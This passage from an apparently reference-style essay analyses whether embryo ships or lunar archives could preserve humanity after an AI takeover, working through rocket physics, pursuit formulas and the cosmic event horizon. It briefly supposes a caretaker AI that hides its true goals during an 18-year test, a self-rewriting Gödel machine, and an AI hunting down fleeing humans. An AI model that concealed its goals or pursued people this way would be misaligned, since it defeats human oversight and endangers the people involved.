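Existing devices also rely on a hospital. The Spanish project has more than 35 researchers and as many outside collaborators, who give the fetus hormones and drugs and watch it around the clock. On an embryo ship, machines would have to do all of this with equipment that had sat idle for decades or centuries. AI might greatly speed up the research, but a human pregnancy would still take nine months, and finding out whether the child is healthy would take years more.

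### A machine as parent and builder

Hein and Baxter sort future AI probes by what they would have to do. An "Explorer" carries out a science programme written on Earth, and a "Philosopher" devises its own. An embryo ship needs a "Founder", which would survey the new star system, mine raw materials, build a habitat, and stock it with plants, animals and the microbes that live in human bodies. It would then gestate the embryos and raise the first generation with no adult present.

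Raising the children may be as hard as the engineering. Crowl and colleagues suggested android parents running a well-programmed expert system with good language skills. Hein and Baxter think this may be optimistic, because nobody fully understands what children get from other people. They mention deaf children in Nicaragua who invented a sign language among themselves in the 1970s, which suggests children can create some culture on their own. But the palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall predicted that a group of infants without adults would develop pathologically and die out.

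A machine parent would be better than none, and today's AI can hold a far better conversation than an expert system from 2012. But nobody knows whether a machine could replace a family, and no experiment could test this ethically. Somebody would also have to decide in advance which religion or politics, if any, the children should learn.

The blog Centauri Dreams also identified child-rearing as the difficult part of Hunt's earlier proposal to send frozen eggs or embryos in a small craft. One reader, commenting there on Hunt's ideas for saving the species, said that if he wanted to "beat the Singularity" (the arrival of runaway AI), he might do better to settle somewhere closer.

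To compare the intelligence the different probes need, Hein and Baxter borrow a measure from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel:

Π = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(g, μ)

Here μ is an environment the AI might face and g a goal it might have there. ν is the probability of the environment, γ the weight of the goal, and V how well the AI can expect to do, from 0 to 1. The sum runs over all environments and goals. An Explorer trained only on conditions in our solar system would score close to zero somewhere very different. A Founder has to score at least as high as a Philosopher, because it has more goals to meet and a mistake can kill everyone in the habitat. Nobody can put numbers into this formula for a real mission, but it shows that the caretaker must work well in places where nobody has tested it.

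An embryo ship therefore carries the alignment problem (how to make a capable AI reliably pursue what people want) with it. The caretaker must be able to run mines and factories, copy much of its own machinery and improvise when plans fail. These are many of the abilities that make an AI dangerous on Earth, and nobody could switch the caretaker off. Hein and Baxter consider a Gödel machine as one design for the Philosopher. It could rewrite any part of its own code, including its goals, whenever it could prove that the change would earn it more reward. They ask how anyone could be sure that such a system would not act harmfully, and leave the question open.

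Engineers who knew how to build a caretaker they could trust would have solved much of the problem the seed is meant to escape. Without that knowledge, the children would grow up under the control of a machine whose real goals nobody knew.

Embryo ships could still be worthwhile, because a careful team might know how to build a trustworthy caretaker even if a careless company elsewhere builds the AI that takes over. The caretaker should also be easier to control if it is well short of superintelligent, as it could be. But a full test would mean letting it raise children for about 18 years, and few of the forecasts allow that much time. Even a perfect result would be weak evidence that the caretaker is trustworthy, because it could hide its goals just as an AI on Earth could.

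Age could also change the probe's AI. Hein and Baxter recall Vernor Vinge's 1972 story "Long Shot", in which an AI pilot loses so much memory on a 10,000-year flight that it forgets the mission's purpose.

Hein and Baxter estimated that by 2050–2060 a spacecraft with the computing power of a human brain would weigh dozens to hundreds of tonnes. In 2018 they also expected human-level AI and the first interstellar probes to arrive at about the same time, around mid-century. Forecasters now expect human-level AI much sooner, but not starships, so a dangerous AI will probably exist well before an embryo ship does.

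### Archives and their readers

Unlike a child, an archive doesn't need a parent, but someone has to be able to read it. The two most detailed proposals would both put the archive on the Moon, but for very different readers.

Turchin and Denkenberger think that if a catastrophe kills every human but spares other animals, a new civilisation might evolve on Earth in about 100 million years and could use the archive to bring humans back. Almost nothing on Earth's surface lasts that long, but the Moon has no weather, and tiny meteorites wear away less than half a millimetre of its surface in a million years. Larger stones are a greater danger. One of about a kilogram should hit any given ten-metre square roughly every 25 million years. A small disk buried one or two metres down would probably survive.

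Turchin and Denkenberger put the minimum size of the archive at about 100 gigabytes, enough for much of human culture and the genetic variety of many people. A human genome takes about 0.7 gigabytes and the text of English Wikipedia about 10. Some commercial disks hold 100 gigabytes and weigh 20 grams, but their makers promise a life of only a thousand years, so the archive would need a more durable material. Turchin and Denkenberger would also store frozen embryos and tissue in the coldest polar craters, but have little hope that any would still be alive.

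Getting someone to notice the archive could cost more than making it. One proposal is a beacon, a clearly artificial pattern of craters pointing to it. Each crater would have to be about 500 metres wide for an early-twentieth-century telescope on Earth to detect the pattern, and making one that size would take a nuclear weapon or a projectile of many thousands of tonnes. Craters of five to ten metres would be much cheaper, but the new civilisation would probably find them only once it had spacecraft.

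The archive's recipient would then have to want humans back. It might fear them, or keep the data and do nothing. The archive would therefore begin with reasons for reviving people and advice on how to avoid the same fate. A recorder could make the advice more useful by storing about 100 kilobytes of news a day until the signal from Earth stopped.

*A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb, 2022) proposes an archive for people already living on the Moon when disaster strikes Earth. It does not need to last millions of years or have a beacon, because settlers would know where it was and could repair it. It can also be far larger. The paper's estimate includes 30 million books (60 terabytes), 84.5 million journal articles (84.5 terabytes), 540,000 films (about 1,080 terabytes) and a month of satellite images (750 terabytes). The largest item is 8,700 terabytes of genetic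 data on known species, which assumes that every species has a genome as long as the human one and allows a factor of ten for variety.

The total is about 10,700 terabytes. On 20-gram disks it would weigh a little over two tonnes, and the books and articles alone would weigh about 29 kilograms. (The total and the weights are this reference's arithmetic.) Settlers could take most of it with them and receive additions by laser. NASA has sent data by laser from the Moon to Earth at 622 megabits per second, though its link from Earth to the Moon was much slower. At the faster rate, a link to the Moon could carry more than 1,000 terabytes a year, easily enough for new books, articles and films.

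Neither proposal suits an AI takeover well. Settlers on the Moon would be within easy reach of an AI that controlled Earth. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that if a new civilisation appears, the catastrophe probably came before humans had built advanced AI. A superintelligence that stayed on Earth and used its resources would be unlikely to leave another species 100 million years to evolve, so only aliens or other escapees would be left to find an archive. An archive on a probe in interstellar space has even worse prospects, since nobody would have a reason to look there.

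### Rockets and the cost of stopping

A rocket speeds up by throwing propellant backwards. If the exhaust leaves at speed u, and the ship's mass falls from m₀ to m₁ as it burns propellant, its change in speed is

Δv = u × ln(m₀/m₁), which means that m₀/m₁ = e^(Δv/u)

This is the low-speed form of the relativistic equation in the section on head starts, and it is accurate enough at a few percent of the speed of light. The starting mass grows exponentially with the final speed, because the rocket must also accelerate the propellant it will burn later. Chemical rockets have an exhaust speed of about 4.5 km/s. To reach 0.01c, or 3,000 km/s, such a rocket would need a starting mass about 10²⁹⁰ times its final mass, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

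A fusion rocket could in theory reach 5% of the speed of light (0.05c). In the 1970s the British Interplanetary Society designed Daedalus, an uncrewed fusion ship with an exhaust speed of roughly 10,000 km/s. With that exhaust speed, a ship with a final mass of 1,000 tonnes would need a starting mass of about 4,500 tonnes to reach 0.05c.

But it would then fly past its destination. Almost nothing in space slows a ship down, so it has to turn its engine around and use as much Δv to stop as it used to speed up. It also has to accelerate its braking propellant, which squares the mass ratio and raises the starting mass from 4,500 tonnes to about 20,000.

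A thousand tonnes is a reasonable guess for a small embryo ship, with around 500 tonnes of shielding, 100 of computers and 400 for everything else. Its kinetic energy at 0.05c is

½mv² = ½ × 10⁶ kg × (1.5 × 10⁷ m/s)² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁰ joules

The world uses about 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year, so this is roughly a fifth of a year's supply. It is only the energy of the moving ship, before any losses and without braking. The engine also has to supply the energy in the exhaust. To start and stop, it would need about 9.5 × 10²⁰ joules, or more than a year and a half of world energy use, even if it wasted nothing. (Apart from the Daedalus exhaust speed, the figures in this worked example are this reference's own.)

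The ship might skip the second burn, and so avoid squaring the mass ratio, by braking against something at its destination. One world-ship design from 1976 would slow down with an electric sail, a set of long charged wires that push against the thin gas of charged particles around a star. Nobody has tested an electric sail on anything near this size.

### From Voyager to laser sails

No existing spacecraft comes close to these speeds. The table shows how long each craft would take to cover the present distance to Alpha Centauri, ignoring the time it needs to speed up. The travel times were calculated for this report.

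| Craft | Speed | Share of c | Years to cover 4.37 light-years | Could it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager 1 | 17 km/s | 0.006% | 77,000 | No |
| Fermi Explorer (proposed) | 23.64 km/s | 0.008% | 55,000 | No |
| Rocket burn close to the Sun (example below) | 45 km/s | 0.015% | 29,000 | No |
| World ships (designs) | 1,500–3,000 km/s | 0.5–1% | 440–870 | Yes, on paper |
| Fusion embryo ship (worked example) | 15,000 km/s | 5% | 87 | Yes, on paper |
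| Daedalus (design) | 36,000 km/s | 12% | 36 | No |
| Gram-sized laser sail (proposed) | 60,000 km/s | 20% | 22 | No |

Fermi Explorer is the closest thing to a seed that anyone is trying to launch, although its purpose is symbolic. Centauri Dreams' *Fermi Explorer* describes a craft of 100 to 200 kilograms that would carry one kilogram of payload, including a copy of the Voyager record. Its founders want to launch it before the end of 2029 for under $15 million. It would make repeated close passes of the Sun for 12 years and leave the solar system around 2043. The cruise to Alpha Centauri would take more than 70,000 years, which is longer than the table shows because the star system will have moved by then. The craft would lose power on the way out and would be too small to track. An AI system worked out the route, and the builders of a seed would have to worry about that kind of involvement.

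The passes near the Sun help because a rocket gains more energy from the same burn when it is already moving fast. NASA's Parker Solar Probe, the fastest spacecraft so far, reached about 192 km/s at ten solar radii from the Sun's centre. A craft holding that speed would reach the nearest star in a little over 6,000 years, the figure Marin used for his simulated voyage. But the probe gained nearly all its speed by falling towards the Sun, and loses it again on the way out. Escaping from that distance takes about 197 km/s. If a craft falling past at exactly that speed fired its engine to gain another 5 km/s, it would leave the solar system at about 45 km/s, but the trip would still take 29,000 years.

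Daedalus is much faster, but it was designed to fly past another star without stopping. It would have weighed about 54,000 tonnes, including 50,000 tonnes of fuel, to carry some 450 tonnes of instruments. Much of the fuel was helium-3, a gas so rare on Earth that the designers planned to collect it from Jupiter.

Laser sails avoid the limits of the rocket equation because the laser that pushes them stays behind. Breakthrough Starshot, a project announced in 2016, proposed using a 100-gigawatt laser to accelerate a sail weighing about a gram to 0.2c in a few minutes. The sail could not slow down at its destination. A gram of the disks described earlier would hold about 5 gigabytes, or seven human genomes, so a probe this light could serve as a very small archive, but it could not carry shielding, machines or a beacon.

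Scaling the method up is difficult because light pushes very weakly. Even with a perfect mirror, a 100-gigawatt beam exerts a force of about 670 newtons, roughly the weight of an adult. By this report's calculation, the beam would take about 700 years to accelerate a 1,000-tonne ship to 0.05c and would have to stay focused on it for nearly 18 light-years. A more powerful laser would shorten this, but any ship that needed years of pushing would depend throughout on whoever controlled the laser, and the AI would control it after a takeover.

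## Whether faster pursuers would catch the seed

The embryo ship in the worked example above would travel at 0.05c, a tenth of the speed of the slowest probes that Armstrong and Sandberg considered. If an AI could build anything like those probes, the seed's main protection would be its head start. A commenter on *Missing the boat*, a 2005 post on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, thought it silly to hope to escape robots by spaceship. The commenter wrote that robots could easily chase the ship down, or talk people out of leaving, if they wanted to.

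### The catch-up formula

Suppose the seed leaves at speed u, and a pursuer follows T years later along the same line at a higher speed w. After t years the seed has travelled ut and the pursuer w(t − T). These are equal when t = wT/(w − u), so the pursuer catches the seed at a distance from Earth of

d = uwT/(w − u)

With speeds as fractions of c and T in years, d is in light-years. The table uses a head start of 30 years, which falls between the middle and long cases. (The calculations below are this reference's own unless they name a source.)

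| Seed's speed | Pursuer's speed | Where they meet | Pursuer's flight time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 km/s (Voyager 1) | 0.5c | 108 times the Earth–Sun distance | 30 hours |
| 0.05c | 0.5c | 1.7 light-years | 3.3 years |
| 0.2c | 0.5c | 10 light-years | 20 years |
| 0.9c | 0.99c | 297 light-years | 300 years |

The distance is proportional to T, so a ship at 0.05c with a ten-year head start would get a little over half a light-year from Earth before being caught. The distance also grows very quickly as the seed's speed approaches the pursuer's. At 0.9c, the chase would take 330 years by Earth's clocks but only about 144 by the passengers', because time passes more slowly on a fast ship. If the two speeds were equal, the pursuer would never catch the seed in flight.

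The formula ignores the time each craft spends speeding up. This flatters the seed, which is probably the heavier of the two.

### Reaching a star first

A seed heading for a star at distance D arrives after D/u years, and the pursuer arrives after T + D/w. The seed gets there first only if

T ≥ D(1/u − 1/w)

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, derives the same condition from the other side, as the longest delay a faster ship can afford.

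The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.25 light-years away. A seed at 0.05c would take 85 years to get there and a pursuer at 0.5c would take 8.5, so the seed would need a head start of about 76 years to arrive first, which is well beyond even the long case. The pursuer's exact speed makes little difference, since a pursuer at the speed of light would raise the required head start only to about 81 years. Doubling the seed's speed to 0.1c would cut it to 34 years against the 0.5c pursuer.

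The next table turns the question round and gives the lowest speed at which a seed would reach Proxima first.

| Head start | Against a pursuer at 0.5c | Against a pursuer at 0.99c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.45c | 0.80c |
| 10 years | 0.23c | 0.30c |
| 50 years | 0.073c | 0.078c |

The fusion embryo ship is too slow in every case. A gram-sized laser sail at 0.2c would need a head start of about 13 years over the slower pursuer, but it could not stop at Proxima.

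A more distant star makes the seed easier to catch, because a seed travelling at 0.05c needs another 18 years of head start for every extra light-year to stay ahead of a pursuer travelling at 0.5c. With a 50-year head start, the seed would stay ahead for only 2.8 light-years, and no star other than the Sun is that close.

### Why arriving first is not escape

A seed that wins the race and settles has stopped moving, but the AI's expansion front has not. The time the settlers have to themselves is

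T − D(1/u − 1/w)

With a 100-year head start, the embryo ship would reach Proxima about 23 years before machines travelling at 0.5c, so the first children would barely have grown up when the machines arrived.

If the seed and the front travel equally fast, the front arrives exactly T years after the settlers do, however far they go. The settlers could move on, but every year they spent at a star would shorten their lead by a year. A crew with a 50-year lead that needed 25 years at each stop to refuel and build would have no lead left after two stops.

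The colony might survive for a while after the front arrives. *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015) allows for a delay between the arrival of the first self-replicating craft and the full use of a region's resources. The delay is usually negligible across cosmological distances, but for a colony it could be decades, which the settlers would spend in the same system as the machines. Sandberg cites an earlier estimate of about 40 years for putting newly reached resources to use.

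Sandberg's model contains a better argument for the settlers. He assumes that nobody can profitably take resources that someone else has claimed, because an advanced defender could threaten to destroy them first, and the invader would then have used resources on the journey and gained nothing. If this held for a human colony, arriving first might be enough to protect it. However, a few hundred people in a new habitat could not convert matter into energy on the huge scale that the threat requires, and carrying it out would probably kill them. Sandberg also notes that the argument fails if the invader wants something other than resources, as an AI would if it was trying to eliminate a possible competitor.

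So a seed that can be outrun or followed escapes only if it never stops, if the AI's expansion stops before reaching it, or if the AI chooses to leave it alone. An archive could drift forever because it needs nothing from a star. Living people would eventually run out of fuel and spare parts, and frozen embryos would have to land somewhere to become people.

### Interception and overrun

To intercept a seed, the AI has to know that the craft exists and roughly where it is. But its expansion front could overrun a settled colony even if the AI didn't know the colony was there, so hiding the launch might prevent an interception without saving the colony.

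The front's machines would be heading for stars and planets, where the raw materials are, so they might pass a ship drifting between stars without coming near it. But if the AI had seen the ship leave, the AI could easily predict its path, because a ship with its engine off travels in almost a straight line.

Once the front has passed a slower seed, the seed also has nowhere left to settle. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) describes a similar problem on a much larger scale, in which a species that sees two very fast civilisations expanding towards it will probably end up trapped between their territories. A single front could trap a seed because it would reach the stars ahead of the ship as well as those behind.

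### The pursuer's difficulties

Catching a small ship in interstellar space is harder than the formula suggests. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller 2017) lists aiming accurately at a star among the unsolved problems of very fast flight, and a ship is a much smaller target. Sandberg simply assumes that an advanced civilisation can aim at distant targets with only minor corrections.

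In the chase between a seed at 0.05c and a pursuer at 0.5c, the seed has a 30-year head start. Even if the AI knew the seed's direction to within one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree), its estimate of the seed's position at the meeting point could still be wrong by 76 million kilometres, or half the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A pursuer that first spotted the seed from 100 times the Earth–Sun distance would have 31 hours before it flew past. To correct that error in time, it would have to move sideways at about 700 km/s, roughly 40 times the speed of Voyager 1.

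The seed could make this harder by dodging. If it changed its sideways speed by only 1 km/s soon after launch, it would be about a billion kilometres off its predicted path when the pursuer arrived, 14 times the earlier error. The AI could radio new directions to the pursuer, but by then the signal would take more than a year and a half to arrive.

When it found the seed, the pursuer could either hit it or match its speed. Hitting it would take less fuel because the pursuer would not need to slow down. A one-kilogram pursuer would strike with the energy of about 2.7 million tonnes of TNT, comparable to a large hydrogen bomb. Matching speeds would require fuel for braking, but would let the AI inspect or capture the seed. A 30-gram replicator using Armstrong and Sandberg's fission rocket would need a launch mass of nearly nine tonnes to do this, compared with 31 tonnes to stop at a star.

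Dust and gas are more dangerous to faster craft. In *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* (2014), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Sandberg says that dust is thin between galaxies but thick in parts of the Milky Way's plane. Gas is also a hazard because, at high speeds, its atoms strike the craft like a particle beam. By the formula in *Space races*, a craft at 0.5c would absorb about 2.4 kilowatts per square metre of its front, less than twice the strength of sunlight near Earth. At 0.99c it would absorb about 1.2 megawatts per square metre. A pursuer doesn't need to go that fast to catch a seed travelling at 0.05c, and its trip would be short, so neither dust nor gas is likely to save the seed.

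The AI could also avoid most of the search by sending a faster machine to wait at the destination, since a seed with living passengers has to stop somewhere. If the AI did not know the destination, it could send a machine to each of the few dozen star systems within about 15 light-years, which it might want to do anyway for their resources. Being hard to find in flight therefore protects an archive, which does not have to stop, much better than it protects people.

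### Later ships that arrive earlier

In A. E. van Vogt's 1944 story "Far Centaurus", travellers spend 500 years on the way to Alpha Centauri and find it already settled by people who left later in faster ships. People may keep putting off a voyage because they expect someone to overtake them, a problem Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called the incentive trap. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) calls the same idea the "incessant obsolescence postulate" and acknowledges that it must eventually stop being true.

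Heller worked out when it stops. If the fastest available speed doubles every h years, and the trip would take τ₀ years for a ship leaving today, a ship that leaves after t years arrives at

t + τ₀/2^(t/h)

years from now. This total is smallest when

t = (h/ln 2) × ln(τ₀ ln 2/h)

If τ₀ is less than h/ln 2, the best time to leave is now. Heller estimated h at 15 years from the growth in speed between an 1804 steam locomotive and Voyager 1. With that value, waiting makes sense only for trips that would take more than about 22 years today. For a trip that would take 100 years today, the best choice is to wait 33 years and arrive 55 years from now. After a correction for relativity, waiting no longer leads to an earlier arrival at Alpha Centauri once ships can reach 19.6% of the speed of light. Heller warns that small changes in the growth rate greatly change the answer, and the historical trend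 is not guaranteed to continue.

By this rule, explorers with an embryo ship capable of 0.05c should wait about 30 years before leaving for Proxima. People fleeing an AI, however, must launch before it takes over. Improving the ship from 0.05c to 0.06c would shorten the trip by 14 years, so waiting up to 14 years for that improvement would give the ship a better chance of arriving before the pursuer. But if the chance of takeover were 10% a year, a ten-year delay would leave only a 35% chance of launching at all.

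The AI can wait much more safely. If its energy supply doubled every year, as Binder's estimate for industry on Earth suggests, the speed it could give a probe of fixed mass would double about every two years. Its probes would then arrive sooner if it delayed any trip longer than about three years, at least until they approached the speed of light. A pursuer that leaves later may therefore be more dangerous than one that leaves immediately.

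Sandberg gives an example in which even the poorer side can win by waiting. One group uses 80% of a solar system's resources to reach a destination 200 light-years away at 0.83c, arriving after 240 years. The other can reach only 0.55c, so it would take 361 years. But if it first spreads to nearby stars and uses their resources to launch a faster ship, it can arrive after 214 years. It has to spend between seven and 40 years gathering resources. An AI would start as the richer side, so it could probably delay longer and still arrive first.

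Sandberg concludes that when two groups with the same level of technology start at the same time, the one with more resources wins unless the other surprises it. He suggests that a stealthy early launch may therefore suit the weaker group. A seed's builders would be attempting roughly this, although they would have weaker technology as well as fewer resources.

A later ship might take most of a galaxy without being any faster. The online essay *Relativistic Colonization* imagines a probe that travels to another galaxy at 0.99c, lands, and only then begins copying itself and spreading from star to star. Ten thousand years later, somebody launches a probe at the same speed that gathers material and copies itself on the way. Its many copies reach the whole galaxy at once. The essay gives the first probe a lead of 20,000 years on arrival, but at equal speeds the lead would still be 10,000. In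 that time the first probe's descendants could spread at most 10,000 light-years, covering about 4% of the area of a disc as wide as the Milky Way and leaving the rest to the newcomers.

The same essay suggests that an early ship with a working society on board could keep doing research and improve its engines, so it might speed up in flight and stay ahead of later ships with the same technology. One commenter objected that the ship would need a great deal of energy to bring any material it collected up to its own speed. Going from 0.99c to 0.999c would also save very little time. The commenter thought an upgrade from 0.1c to 0.2c made more sense, and that is closer to the speeds a seed might reach. The ship would still need about four times the kinetic energy, and a crew that can barely maintain its ship is unlikely to find the energy or build the engine.

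### The best case for the seed

*Outrunning the law* (Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2015) is much more optimistic about fugitives. It considers criminals fleeing the police in deep space, and weaker groups fleeing stronger ones. It concludes that any reasonably large space-faring group could escape relatively easily, probably by leaving at a significant fraction of the speed of light. A group already travelling at the highest practical speed would keep its lead for as long as it kept going.

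But the fugitives in this argument can expand their industry to use whatever resources they find, and can automate much of the work. The builders of a seed would have to launch before they had such an industry, or get it from the AI they were trying to escape. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that the stronger group could expand first to prevent anyone from escaping. According to *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, whoever expands first has an overwhelming advantage if practical speeds exceed about 0.75c. A seed travelling at 0.05c would not have that advantage.

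The seed would do better if the front were slow. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) distinguishes aggressive expansion, in which the frontier moves at a large fraction of the speed of the ships, from a slower spread driven by population growth. The difference comes mainly from how long the machines stop between journeys. If each hop is h light-years long, the ships travel at w, and the machines spend s years at each star before sending more, the front moves at

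h/(h/w + s)

With five-light-year hops at 0.5c and stops of five years, the front moves at a third of the speed of light. If the machines needed 500 years to copy themselves, as in the 1980 design mentioned earlier, it would move at about 0.01c, and a seed at 0.05c could outrun it with no head start. The seed would reach a star 100 light-years away after 2,000 years, and the front would arrive about 8,200 years later.

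Even slower fronts are possible. Armstrong and Sandberg cite estimates of 50 million to one billion years for slow ships to settle the Milky Way's disc, which implies average speeds of 0.2% to 0.01% of the speed of light. The embryo ship would be at least 25 times faster, but a seed travelling at Voyager's speed would be slower than even the slowest of these fronts.

However, the AI's ships can travel faster than its front. In the 500-year example, the AI could send a single craft at 0.5c directly to the seed's new home and reach it in 200 years. It could also send craft directly to many distant stars instead of hopping between neighbouring ones, which would bring the speed of the front close to that of the ships. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) treats this as the normal result for any ambitious civilisation. A slow front would protect a colony only if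 the AI's replicators took centuries to copy themselves and the AI was in no hurry.

The front might never leave the solar system, or might stop after a few stars. The same paper argues that such restraint is unstable, because everyone has to agree not to expand, while launching one fast self-replicating craft is enough to start the expansion. The argument is weaker for a single AI that controls everything, since it needs nobody else's agreement. It becomes stronger if that AI makes many copies of itself that could come to disagree.

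The halt would have to be permanent, or nearly so. Suppose the AI stayed at home for 1,000 years while human settlers spread outwards at an average of 0.05c, and it then began expanding at 0.5c. With T = 1,000 in the catch-up formula, it would overtake the outermost humans about 56 light-years from Earth, a little over a century after its machines set out.

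## Whether cosmic expansion could put a seed out of reach

A seed that travels as fast as its pursuer keeps its lead until it arrives, then starts to lose it. The expansion of the universe might prevent this, because some galaxies will eventually be too far away for anything from Earth to reach. *AI Safety without Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes sending human biological information, or anything else worth protecting, towards the cosmic event horizon at or near the speed of light. Once enough time had passed, nothing leaving Earth could reach it.

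This plan assumes only that a superintelligence cannot break the laws of physics, and it would work even if AI companies were careless and governments did nothing. The post calls it a last resort, since people on Earth could never reach the information either, and acknowledges that it would be very hard to carry out and might take longer than building superintelligence.

### Expansion and the horizon

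The space between distant galaxies is growing, and the growth is speeding up. Cosmologists attribute the acceleration to dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space. In the standard model of cosmology, its density never changes, and distances between galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years.

Comoving distance leaves out this growth by using a grid that stretches with space, so a galaxy 10 billion light-years away today stays about 10 billion comoving light-years away however far it recedes. Light crosses this grid more and more slowly. It covers one comoving light-year in a year today, but will need two years once distances have doubled and four once they have doubled again. Even with unlimited time, it can cover only a finite comoving distance.

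The cosmic event horizon has a radius of 16.5 billion light-years, according to *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021). The region inside it contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those visible today. Each year, the radius shrinks by about one light-year and an average of three more galaxies move out of reach.

Galaxies more than about 14.4 billion light-years away recede from Earth faster than light. Light leaving Earth now can still reach some of them, because the expanding space behind it helps carry it outwards, so a seed would not necessarily be safe there.

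Gravity holds the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies together in the Local Group, and cosmic expansion will not separate them. Expansion will therefore never put a seed that stays in the group out of reach. Even leaving the Milky Way requires a speed of about 0.2% of the speed of light, about 35 times that of Voyager 1.

A slow craft doesn't get far beyond the group either, because as it coasts it gradually loses speed relative to the galaxies it passes. A craft would need a speed of over 0.01c to get beyond the Virgo cluster, about 50 million light-years away, according to *Seven Novel Observational Tests of General Relativity* (2022). By this reference's calculation, the embryo ship at 0.05c would coast to a halt about 400 million light-years from Earth, less than 3% of the way to the horizon.

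### What a head start buys

Suppose the seed and the pursuer both travel at almost exactly the speed of light, and the pursuer leaves T years later. The seed can reach anything within 16.5 billion light-years, and the pursuer can reach all of that except the outermost T light-years. With a 30-year head start, that outermost shell would contain about 90 of the 20 billion galaxies the seed could reach.

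Nobody can say today which 90 galaxies are in the shell, because the shell is only 30 light-years thick and estimates of the horizon's distance vary by far more than that. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2022) puts the horizon at 16.6 billion light-years, and the figures in *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) imply 16.7 billion. These estimates differ from Ord's by up to 200 million light-years. Settlers would need to aim for a galaxy to live in, but an archive could drift into the shell without aiming at any particular one.

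They would also have a long wait, since even light would take about 350 billion years to enter the shell, by this report's calculation from Ord's figures. The smallest stars should still be burning then.

Expansion lengthens the seed's lead at nearer galaxies but does not make them safe. If two craft leave 30 years apart at almost the speed of light and distances grow fivefold during the trip, they arrive 150 years apart. The next table shows the effect for a 30-year head start, using Ord's travel times. The leads are this reference's calculations and assume that neither craft loses speed.

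| Share of reachable galaxies closer than the destination | Travel time | Seed's lead on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 billion years | 150 years |
| 90% | 60 billion years | 900 years |
| 99% | 100 billion years | 9,400 years |

The machines would still reach the settlers, but only after nine thousand years, compared with 30 years at a star in the Milky Way.

### The speed needed

A coasting seed must travel extremely close to the speed of light to reach the safe shell. Let β be its speed divided by c, and γ = 1/√(1 − β²) the Lorentz factor, which is also the factor by which time slows on board. Heyl, in *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, shows that after launch βγ falls in inverse proportion to the expansion of space, so it halves when distances double.

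A very fast craft keeps almost level with light until distances have grown by a factor of about γ. After that it slows noticeably and drops behind. If a is the factor by which distances have grown since launch, the comoving distance it loses to light over the whole trip is

shortfall = ∫ (c − v)/a dt ≈ 17.3 billion light-years/βγ

The 17.3 billion light-years is the horizon's eventual size in ordinary, not comoving, distance. The seed escapes a light-speed pursuer if its shortfall is less than T light-years, so βγ must exceed 17.3 billion/T. For a 30-year head start, γ must exceed about 580 million. The table also gives this calculation for the three head starts used earlier. All its figures are this reference's own, except Ord's rate of three galaxies a year.

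| Head start | Galaxies in the safe shell | Lorentz factor needed | Energy per kilogram | Years of present world energy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 17 billion | 1.6 × 10²⁷ joules | 2.6 million |
| 10 years | 30 | 1.7 billion | 1.6 × 10²⁶ joules | 260,000 |
| 30 years | 90 | 580 million | 5.2 × 10²⁵ joules | 86,000 |
| 50 years | 150 | 350 million | 3.1 × 10²⁵ joules | 52,000 |

The finished Dyson swarm that Armstrong and Sandberg describe could supply the energy for the 30-year case in under a second, even if half the energy were wasted, but only the AI is likely to have such a swarm.

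The cargo would also have to last. If the seed launched at a Lorentz factor of 580 million, about 15 billion years would pass on board before it slowed to 70% of the speed of light, compared with the universe's current age of 13.8 billion years. A faster launch would shorten this time but take proportionally more energy.

These requirements are so extreme because the pursuer is assumed to travel at the speed of light. If the pursuer coasts too, the seed only has to at least match its launch speed. Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes, at 0.99c, have a Lorentz factor of about 7 and would stop more than two billion light-years short of the horizon. A seed with a Lorentz factor of 20 could end up over a billion light-years beyond them, and launching it would take about a day of world energy use per kilogram. The AI could respond by launching a faster probe. At these distances, a small advantage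 in speed matters far more than a head start of decades, and the AI is more likely to have that advantage.

### Gas and radiation in the way

Intergalactic space is not quite empty. In the first several billion years, when the gas is densest, a craft would run into roughly 15 grams of it for every square metre of its front. That sounds harmless, but at a Lorentz factor of 580 million, a craft that absorbs one part in 580 million of its own mass loses half its Lorentz factor. To end up in the 30-year shell, it would need almost 9,000 tonnes of mass behind every square metre of its front, the weight of a column of water nearly nine kilometres long. (These are this reference's estimates.)

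Dust would strike even harder. Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015) calculate in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* that, at a Lorentz factor of 100 million, a grain weighing a hundred-trillionth of a gram would hit with the energy of about 24 kilograms of TNT. At the speed needed here, the energy would be nearly six times as great.

A thin craft might let much of the gas pass through, but it would still run into the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. At a Lorentz factor of a million, this radiation pushes on the craft far less than the gas does, according to *Intergalactic spaceflight*. Above a factor of about 120 million, however, the microwaves strike the hull as gamma rays energetic enough to create electron-positron pairs. Yurtsever and Wilkinson think technology is least likely to overcome this effect.

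Their approximate drag formula gives a drag pressure of about half of normal air pressure at a Lorentz factor of 580 million. By this reference's calculation, a craft with one tonne of mass per square metre of frontal area would get no farther, however fast it started, than if it had left at a Lorentz factor of 20 million in empty space. It would stop nearly 900 light-years short of the horizon, so a 30-year head start would not put it out of reach.

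### Engines that keep firing

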